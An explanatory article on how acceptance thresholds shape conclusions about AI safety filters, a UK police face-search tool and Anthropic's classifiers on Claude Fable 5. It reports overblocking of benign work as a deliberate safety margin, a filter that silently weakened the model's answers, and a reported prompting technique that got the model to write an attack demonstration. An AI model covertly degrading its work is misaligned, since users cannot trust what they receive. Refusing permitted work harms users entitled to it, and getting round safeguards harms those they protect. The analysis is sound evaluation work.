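# How thresholds for accepting or rejecting AI outputs affect conclusions about deployment

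## Scores, thresholds and the conclusions that rest on them

Many AI products include a step that determines whether an output is used. A safety filter lets most requests through and blocks the rest. A document-reading system processes the easy cases itself and sends the hard ones to a person. In these systems, software gives each item a numerical score, and the system accepts or rejects the item depending on whether the score falls above or below a fixed value, called the threshold.

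People measure AI systems with a threshold for accepting or rejecting outputs in place, and use the results to draw deployment conclusions, such as that a filter is safe enough to launch, that one model beats another, or that a system can take over a piece of work. Someone chose that threshold, and a different choice would change some of these conclusions but not others. Working out which ones mostly takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

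Google's *Safety and content filters*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Gemini models, gives an example in which a developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter gives the reply a harassment score of 0.716 on a scale from 0 to 1, converts that to "medium", and blocks the reply because the developer has chosen to block anything rated "low" or above. If the developer had chosen to block only replies rated "high", the same reply would go through.

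Thresholds apply at four points in and around a product. Filters like this one cover two of them. Google's *Safety settings* explains that they check both the prompt and the response, and if either is blocked, the developer's program gets an error message instead of text. The third point is the choice between candidate answers. Some systems generate several responses and pick one with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score responses. A response has to beat the score of its best rival, or a fixed minimum if the system has one. Reward scores can also be used to flag a single answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) does this for a language model's step-by-step solutions to maths problems, with one threshold on a reward model's score. The fourth point is the safety test used to decide whether to release the product, where the pass mark is a threshold for accepting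 or rejecting the whole system.

### Error rates, base rates and AUROC

A filter can miss a harmful request or flag a benign one. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) measures both mistakes by counting the requests that score above the threshold. The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that do, and the false positive rate is the share of benign requests that do. The two rates at the threshold in use are the system's operating point, a term that *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses in comparing detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Raising the threshold can only lower the two rates or leave them unchanged, so fewer false alarms generally come with more misses.

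Both rates are calculated from requests already known to be harmful or harmless. A person reading the filter's alerts knows that the filter fired and wants to know whether the request was harmful. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) raises this problem in medicine and calls true and false positive rates irrelevant to the choice of treatment. That is a little strong, since anyone who also knows how common the disease is can use them to calculate the more useful number, precision, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, define as correct flags divided by all flags. *DACTYL* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written text, explains that the false positive rate is the share of all innocent cases that are flagged, whereas precision is calculated over everything the detector flagged.

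The link between the two is the base rate, or how common the thing is. The definition in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) is the proportion of occurrences in the sample. Writing π for the base rate, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless the false positive rate is tiny too.

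Research papers on detectors most often lead with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Bandeira and colleagues interpret AUROC more usefully as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. AUROC does not depend on any particular threshold, so, as Howard and colleagues point out, it does not help in choosing one.

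### A million requests a day

Take a service that receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate is 0.1%. Benign requests get scores that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful requests get scores that follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 3. The numbers are invented, though the set-up is a standard one that Bandeira and colleagues use as a textbook exercise. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, a threshold τ gives

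$$\text{TPR}=\Phi(3-\tau),\qquad \text{FPR}=\Phi(-\tau)$$

| Threshold | Benign requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 66,700 | 933 | 1.4% |
| 2.0 | about 22,700 | 841 | 3.6% |
| 2.5 | about 6,200 | 691 | 10% |
| 3.0 | about 1,350 | 500 | 27% |

Suppose the operator raises the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5. The share of attacks caught falls from 84% to 69%, so it is still true that the filter catches most attacks. That claim holds until the threshold reaches 3.0, where the filter catches exactly half. The claim that one flag in ten is real is true at 2.5 but badly wrong at 2.0, where the figure is one in 28. AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983, at both thresholds, so a reader who saw only the AUROC could not tell which threshold was in use.

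The mix of cases matters as much as the threshold. On a test set that is half harmful, the same filter has a precision of 97% at threshold 2.0 and 99% at 2.5, so hardly anyone would think it important which one is used. Test sets like that are common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), for instance, pairs ethical with unethical sequences of steps by AI agents, 1,000 in all, to test whether a monitor can foresee a bad ending. It grades monitors by F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate into one number. One very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas. A monitor that flags everything gets exactly that score when half the cases are bad, so the model very probably flagged everything. Three models built as safety guards averaged between 0.175 and 0.261. If only one case in a thousand were bad, flagging everything would score about 0.002.

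Because most real prompts are benign, some researchers choose a false positive rate first and then report what the detector catches at that rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which covers detecting malicious instructions slipped into a model's input, uses false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even at 1%, the filter in the invented service flags about 10,000 benign requests to catch 750 harmful ones.

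Tehabsim and colleagues found several types of jailbreak on which detectors had a high AUROC but caught few attacks at the threshold. With the same AUROC, the detectors would have caught substantially more if the scores for attacks and for harmless inputs had followed bell curves of equal width.

### Four kinds of conclusion

It helps to sort deployment conclusions into levels, rankings, shapes and gaps between groups, because a moving threshold treats them differently.

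A level is a rate taken by itself, such as "the filter catches 84% of attacks". Levels change with the threshold, and they are easy to get wrong even when the threshold is fixed. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) audited public code for guardrails that judge AI agents by text similarity. For one classifier, the code reported a false positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but a direct count of decisions gives 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. The code had interpolated between neighbouring thresholds instead of counting. Counting changed the false positive rate in 19 of 21 configurations but did not change the ranking that AUROC measures.

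Which of two filters catches more attacks can depend on the threshold. Suppose the filter above has a rival whose benign scores follow the same curve, and whose harmful scores have a higher mean, 4, but twice the spread. Both filters flag the same share of benign traffic at any given threshold, so they differ only in how many attacks they catch. At 1.5 the original catches 933 attacks and the rival 894. At 2.0 both catch 841, and at 2.5 the rival leads by 773 to 691. The tipping point, the threshold at which the conclusion reverses, is therefore 2.0. AUROC is higher for the original, 0.983 to 0.963, so choosing by AUROC would give the wrong filter to anyone operating above that point. The ranking doesn't always reverse. A rival with a mean of 4 and the original spread would catch more attacks at every threshold.

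A conclusion about how a result varies with something else can hold at more than one threshold, even when the result itself differs. Suppose harmful requests become ten times rarer, falling from 1,000 to 100 in a million. The lower rate is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking. Precision then falls from 3.6% to 0.4% at threshold 2.0, and from 10% to 1.1% at threshold 2.5. It is about three times as high at the second threshold, but it drops roughly tenfold at both.

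Raising a threshold can make a filter look fairer by one measure and less fair by another. Suppose that benign requests from one group of users, perhaps people writing in a second language, score half a point higher on average than everyone else's. At a threshold of 2.0, the filter wrongly flags 6.7% of that group's requests and 2.3% of everyone else's. At 2.5, the figures are 2.3% and 0.6%. The difference between the two rates falls from 4.4 percentage points to 1.7, but their ratio rises from 2.9 to 3.7.

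### What each error costs

Bandeira and colleagues call the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter", and the technical rules for setting it support that view. One common rule picks the operating point nearest to a perfect classifier's. For the filter above, that means a threshold of 1.5 and about 67,700 flags a day. Another flags whatever is more likely harmful than not, which means a threshold of 3.8, fewer than 300 flags a day, and nearly four in five attacks getting through. The first rule gives equal weight to the two error rates, and the second treats a missed attack as exactly as bad as a wrongly blocked request. Few operators would knowingly accept either weighting. Moving from 2.0 to 2.5 spares about 16,500 benign requests a day and lets 150 more attacks through, so it is worth doing only if a missed attack does less damage than 110 wrongful blocks. Operators cannot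 determine that from the scores, partly because scores usually measure the likelihood of harm and not its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a developer might consider the second more severe.

Formal methods take the cost as an input. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a release threshold for a model that has come through adversarial testing without a failure. Let L be how many times costlier it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and let O₀ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Then

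$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

and the clean result has to be at most τ times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. With L at 100 and even odds, τ is 0.01. That takes a sample of at least 915 if the harm occurs once in 100 trials, and at least 92,097 if it occurs once in 10,000. The derivation is sound, but the 100 is somebody's opinion.

An operator who caps the error rate on a system's answers at 1% also implicitly sets a penalty for declining to answer. The classical rule is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds a stated penalty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) notes that this penalty is hard to state when it and the loss are in different units, such as staff hours and patients harmed. An operator can instead cap the error rate on the answers the system gives, or fix the share of cases it must answer. The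 paper proves that all three approaches lead to the same strategy, a threshold on each case's expected loss.

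## A police face-search threshold raised and lowered again in the United Kingdom

In late 2024 British police raised the threshold on a face-search tool, disliked the results, and lowered it again within weeks. The tool searches the Police National Database, which pools records from forces across the United Kingdom. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a shop's CCTV, as the probe image. Software from the firm Cognitec compares the face with about 19 million custody photos, which police take of people they detain, and gives each a similarity score. The officer gets a list of the photos that score above the threshold, best match first, up to a maximum number. If no photo scores high enough, the list is empty.

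The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software that forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month. Police treat the results as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, then an investigating officer checks the match and looks for something else that links the person to the crime. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it uses pictures of past events, whereas live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera.

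### Raised, then lowered

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, had found the software more likely to suggest the wrong person when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council restored the earlier threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) bases this account on the council's own documents, which put the share of searches returning a possible match at 56% before the increase and 14% after it.

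Police in England and Wales ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. That is about 21,000 a month. If 56% of searches return at least one face, that is about 11,800 a month, compared with about 2,950 if 14% do.

Accounts of the timing differ a little. Wilding and Boffey say the council reversed the increase the month after ordering it. The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, reviewed the episode in 2026. Biometric Update's trade news article on that review, *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024. Either way, the police had very little time to find out what they lost by using the higher threshold.

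The public found out more than a year later, when the Home Office published NPL's test on 4 December 2025. The next day, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In it, a deputy commissioner said the regulator had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

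### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test in which 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, posed for custody-style photos, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies. NPL put one custody-style photo of each volunteer in a database with about 180,000 real custody photos, about 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black and White). It then ran 3,513 searches for people whose photo was in the database and 3,914 for people whose photo it had removed. The first set gives the true positive rate. In the second set, every search that returns a face counts as a false positive.

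With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and the groups hardly differed. But with no threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the database always returns a list of strangers. Applying a threshold gives these rates:

| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
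| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.80 the software wrongly returned someone in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.1% of searches for white women, which is where Wilding and Boffey get their figure of almost 100 times as often. That ratio is fragile because white women account for roughly 800 of the searches, so 0.1% is about one search. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.75 the two rates are 38.5% and 3.2%, a ratio of 12, and at 0.70 they are 71.6% and 14.9%, a ratio of less than 5. The difference in percentage points instead grows as the threshold falls, from about 1 point at 0.85 to 10 at 0.80, 35 at 0.75 and 57 at 0.70. The invented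 filter's two groups showed the same pattern. For a woman whose photo is in the database, the difference is the better guide, because it is closer to her extra chance of being listed by mistake.

NPL found no significant gap in false positives at 0.85, but this does not show that the bias disappears there, because the gap had become too small for a test of this size to measure. A rate of 0.2% is about eight searches out of 3,914, and, judging by the percentages for each group, nearly all of them were searches for Black women.

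At 0.90, the software found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects, and all of these differences are significant. It found 83.0% of Black men, missing about one in six. At 0.80, the rate for every ethnic group was within about a point of 99%. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 therefore removes false matches that mainly affected Black women and Asian people, but adds missed matches that most affect Black men. NPL points out that a false match affects somebody in the custody database, who may become a suspect, while a missed match mostly hurts the investigation and the victim. On the laboratory's photos, 0.85 looks like a good compromise, since it lowers the true positive rate by 1.6 points and cuts false positives more than tenfold.

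These figures give each group equal weight, but real police searches don't. NPL also recalculated the results at 0.70 with probe images in the same proportions as arrests, about 69% of which were of white men. Only 13% of searches for someone not in the database then returned somebody, against 34% with equal groups, because the software makes few errors with white men. Black women were 1% of those arrested but 9% of the people wrongly ranked first, and Asian men were 7% of those arrested but 27% of those wrongly ranked first. The test database held equal numbers from each group, which the national one surely does not, so the real proportions will differ. NPL concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the bias in the software.

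### Whether useful leads were lost

The council's documents state that the higher threshold greatly reduced bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The main published evidence for that impact is that the share of searches returning a face, correct or not, fell from 56% to 14%.

The software ranks correct faces above wrong ones far better than chance, so a higher threshold should remove a larger proportion of the wrong matches than of the correct ones. If searches with a possible match fell by three-quarters overall, correct matches probably fell by less than that and wrong ones by more.

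NPL's figures allow a tighter estimate if police photos are as easy to match as the laboratory's and the raised threshold was no higher than 0.90. In that case, the software would still have found at least 91.9% of the people who were in the database. Only 14% of searches returned anyone at the raised threshold, so the right person could have been in the database in at most about 15% of searches (14 ÷ 0.919). At the old threshold, at least about 41 of every 56 searches that returned a possible match would therefore have returned only strangers.

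Police photos are harder to match, and NPL warns that scores shift with image quality and that the threshold may need adjusting to suit. Essex Police's live system, which uses different software, suggests how large the effect can be. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that NPL found the system recognised 89% of people on a watchlist in a laboratory test. When the force sent paid actors past its own cameras, the system recognised 50.7%. If blurred CCTV stills lower scores on the national database to the same degree, a higher threshold would have removed many correct matches along with the wrong ones. The inspectorate did conclude that correct and wrong matches both fell.

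However, a larger database produces more false matches. In an earlier NPL test of live recognition, reported by Computer Weekly, the false match rate rose tenfold, from one person in 60,000 to one in 6,000, when the watchlist grew from 1,000 faces to 10,000. The national database is about 100 times the size of the one in the Cognitec test, so a false positive rate of 0.2% there could become something like 20% in use. This estimate is crude, because errors cluster in particular groups and the real mix of photos is different, but it suggests that many of the 56% were strangers even if the threshold was fairly strict.

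The police could settle the question with records of their own searches, by counting the confirmed identifications and the wrong candidates that scored between the old threshold and the new one. The confirmed identifications are leads the change would have lost. Removing the wrong candidates would have saved officers' time and avoided visits to innocent people.

A rougher check would be to see whether software identifications fell when the national threshold went up, using monthly totals for each search system. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) printed annual totals that Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained through a freedom of information request. In the year to March 2025 the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects. It identified 10,431 of them, 2,126 with face-recognition software. Neville complained that people still did four-fifths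 of the work.

Most forces are unlikely to have good enough records for this. The inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much the searches contributed to investigations. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, but LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two had audited the correct number, seven had no auditor, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

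### Officers as the safeguard

Police defend the lower threshold by pointing to the value of a match and to who checks it. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without retrospective search and typically minutes with it. It also describes how police ran CCTV images through the software and arrested Craig Walters within 48 hours of an attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the council's lead for the database, defended the reversal in a statement carried by DESIblitz, saying the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public.

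A low threshold is easier to defend if a person checks every result, because a false match then takes up a minute of an operator's time, whereas a missed match may leave an offender free. NPL deliberately left that human check out of its test, so its false positive rates describe the lists that officers receive, not the people who end up as suspects.

The argument depends on officers being good at rejecting a stranger whom the software has picked out of 19 million faces because he looks like the suspect. The evidence on their training is not reassuring. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third did not know that a match fails to meet the legal standard for identification evidence. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (November 2026) reported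 that some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a match, and that officers had relied too heavily on a match in a small number of cases.

Officers wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. It is harder to attribute such arrests to the national database's threshold. As of November 2025, according to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of that database, though nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. The inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

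Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether facial recognition is useful only to people who will accept its biases. He added that false matches waste police resources. That second point deserves more attention than it has had, because the forces based their own case on effectiveness. If most of the 56% were strangers, the forces were asking for the return of a lot of checking as well as some leads.

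### Live cameras and an older dispute

Lowering the threshold by 0.02 reversed a finding about bias in live facial recognition. NPL tested the NEC system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, with watchlists of thousands of people. The police summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), mentions settings at which demographic groups did not differ significantly. Computer Weekly gives the threshold as 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at 0.58 and 0.56, false positives rose and there was a statistically significant imbalance that disadvantaged Black people.

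Both forces have since raised their thresholds. The Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, and South Wales Police uses the same threshold but lets officers go lower only with a full written rationale, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. POST counts 2,067 true alerts among the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 in 2024–25. Ten false alerts is a good result, but too few to show whether the errors fall evenly across groups.

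Essex Police said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to get equal false positive rates across groups. That figure came from NPL's test of NEC's software, but Essex used software from another firm, Corsight. Scores from different algorithms are not on the same scale, so the figure could not be used to predict Corsight's error rates. In practice, Essex used a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale.

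Two tests disagreed even with the right software and threshold. NPL found that the Essex system recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men at a threshold of 55, and judged the difference not significant. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that Cambridge University researchers, working from the trial with paid actors, found the system significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. At 0.90, Cognitec's software was more likely to miss Black men than any other group, so the direction of the gap also depends on the algorithm. Essex had already paused its deployments, the last of which was in August 2025.

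People were arguing about which threshold counts well before these events. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but about 20% of Congress. The ACLU had used Amazon's default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work, and that its own test at 99%, against a much larger set of faces, had produced no false matches. Both results can be true, but Amazon's answer works as a defence only if police customers change the default. A 99% threshold also misses some true matches, as the Cognitec figures at 0.90 illustrate.

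### The replacement

The Home Office has chosen to deal with the bias by buying new software. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*, it and the police chiefs told the ICO that they were relying on staff training, oversight reporting, equality assessments and plans to replace the algorithm. That list does not include a higher threshold. The database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, and a Cognitec manager said in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that later versions, up to 5.9, had significantly reduced bias.

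In December 2025 the Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's own summary, the setting police use has a more than 99% chance of finding the right person. In NPL's results the true positive rate is 99.0% at 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80 NPL found significant differences by sex, ethnicity and age, and the gaps were wider at lower thresholds. The Home Office's description of the bias as confined to "a limited set of circumstances" is hard to reconcile with those results.

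Nothing published since suggests that the police have raised the threshold. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-comparison software, gives the inspectors' figures for the year to March 2026: 291,341 searches, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Forces were getting matches in 56% of searches before the threshold was increased, although a change in the photos they submit could also explain the higher rate. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in November 2026 that police were still searching "at biased settings".

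The replacement comes from the firm Idemia. Officials planned to test it in early 2026 and expected it to be in operation that year, but by November 2026 the Home Office was promising that forces could start using it in 2027. Its claims about the software have become stronger. The summary of December 2025 said that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". Later that month a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it "has no statistically significant bias", and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes it simply as "without bias". Only the first claim mentions settings, and whether it holds in 2027 will depend on the threshold that the police choose.

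## Claude Fable 5: how its safety classifiers changed its benchmark rankings

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners who use it to defend important software, and made Claude Fable 5 available to the general public. Both have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, but Anthropic put extra safety classifiers around Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request, the user gets either a refusal or an answer from an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, depending on the product.

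Companies that test AI models then had to decide how to score questions that Fable 5 had not answered. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second if they accepted the weaker model's answers and 94th if they marked those questions wrong.

The testers of the police face-search software had a numerical threshold, but Anthropic publishes none for Fable 5's classifiers and has changed them mainly by retraining. The case shows how much the results depend on which requests Fable 5 answers, but it cannot show the effect of changing a single number.

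### How a request gets blocked

The cybersecurity filter works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. First, a probe, a small classifier that needs little compute, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The system then combines the results from both classifiers to determine whether to block the conversation.

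An attack has to trip both stages before the system blocks it, and so does a benign request. Write $s_1$ for the share of requests that the probe escalates and $s_2$ for the share of escalated requests that the second stage blocks. The share blocked overall is

$$s = s_1 \times s_2$$

and the formula applies separately to attacks and to benign requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe escalates 99% of attacks and 5% of benign requests, and the second stage then blocks 98% of the escalated attacks and 2% of the escalated benign requests. The system catches 97% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of benign requests. The probe can afford a low threshold, because a false alarm there costs only some computing time. An attack that the probe misses never reaches the second stage at all.

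Anthropic based the design on its earlier constitutional classifiers, which are trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a system with one classifier on the prompt and another on the response, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) added the low-compute first stage and reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. Those systems covered a narrow set of requests, chiefly about weapons capable of mass casualties. Fable 5's classifiers cover most of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival and work on building frontier AI models. They probably trigger so much more often mainly because they cover more topics.

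The response to a blocked request depends on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answers as a fallback, with a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason unless they have turned on the fallback. In some other interfaces the fallback is automatic, and the only record of it is an event in the session log.

### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests it believes are harmless, and it calls this band of requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Enlarging the margin is equivalent to lowering the score threshold for blocking.

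A later post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses);
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, or finding flaws that other tools can already find;
- benign use, such as debugging, secure coding and reading logs after an incident.

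Anthropic aims to block everything in the first two classes. It allows many low-risk requests but still blocks a large fraction of them, and it regards any block on benign work as a probable false positive caused by the margin.

The margin also defends against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly, and only for one kind of request, so the attacker gains little if the requests just beyond the boundary are harmless. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor in this sense.

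Anthropic's first filter against frontier AI development weakened the model's abilities during such work without telling the user. Two days after launch, following criticism, the company replaced it with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced on the blog of Willison (2026), a developer who writes about language models, Anthropic said that hidden safeguards can be narrower and produce "very few false positives", while visible ones need a wider boundary to be robust because people can probe them. It called the hidden version the wrong trade-off and apologised.

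### How often the classifiers fire

Ordinary users rarely trigger the classifiers. At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback, a figure repeated by Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models and tested Fable 5 before its release. When Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, about 8% of tasks triggered a fallback, mostly science questions. Anthropic's engineers saw fallbacks on 20.9% of attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that models complete by typing commands in a computer terminal. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives a fallback rate of about 35% for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes. On ExploitBench, where the model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

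| Traffic, with the June classifiers | Share refused or sent to the fallback |
|---|---|
| Benign prompts on sensitive subjects | 0.01% |
| Sessions in ordinary use | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| ExploitBench | 99.3% |

The first row is Anthropic's published measure of over-refusal, based on harmless prompts in seven languages covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Fable 5 did as well on it as any model in the comparison. Anthropic ran the test with fallback switched on, so a prompt that Opus 4.8 answered presumably did not count as refused, and the prompts were not chosen to sit near the boundaries of biology or hacking. Vals AI, another testing company, met refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, whereas someone choosing a model by Anthropic's measure would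 expect hardly any refusals.

The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per exchange or per session. A classifier that wrongly flags one exchange in a thousand would interrupt nearly 10% of 100-exchange sessions if its mistakes were independent. Anthropic's classifiers check conversations as they unfold, and on ExploitBench they took 27 turns on average to fire. Long agent tasks therefore have many more chances to trigger them than single questions do, so the 0.05% in the earlier research is a poor guide to how often an all-day coding session will be interrupted.

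### The boundary moves, June to September

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that fallbacks on benign requests should decline with further testing (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

The first change made the cybersecurity filter stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had by then established that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities,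 and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By its own account, then, it had extended the filter to cover routine defensive work. It acknowledged that the new classifier flags more benign requests during everyday coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across the company's products. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still fall back, by then to a newer model, Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students.

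Anthropic did this by rewriting the constitution to describe the permitted uses in detail, producing new training data from it, and retraining the classifier. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have cut fallbacks, but it would probably have missed more attacks. Retraining can reduce false positives without missing more attacks, because a retrained classifier can better separate benign requests from attacks. Anthropic says that the boundary moved towards the dangerous end and that the classifier got better at telling benign from dual-use questions. The company checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without the true positive rates from before and after, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive policy.

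Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. The biology figure most likely refers to the August change, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

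Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Anthropic describes the result as a "wider safety margin" with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A better classifier could achieve this, but so could a change of definition, because Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the classifier isn't meant to block that use. If the company had decided that searches of source code were acceptable but kept blocking them all, its false positive rate would have risen even though the classifier's decisions stayed the same.

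Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives a rough outside check on the cybersecurity figure. In Anthropic's June run, Fable 5 fell back on 20.9% of attempts. In Vals AI's September run, Fable 5.1 fell back on 23 of 267 tasks, or 8.6%. The drop of nearly 60% is close to the number Axios reported, but the two runs used different settings and the match may be partly luck.

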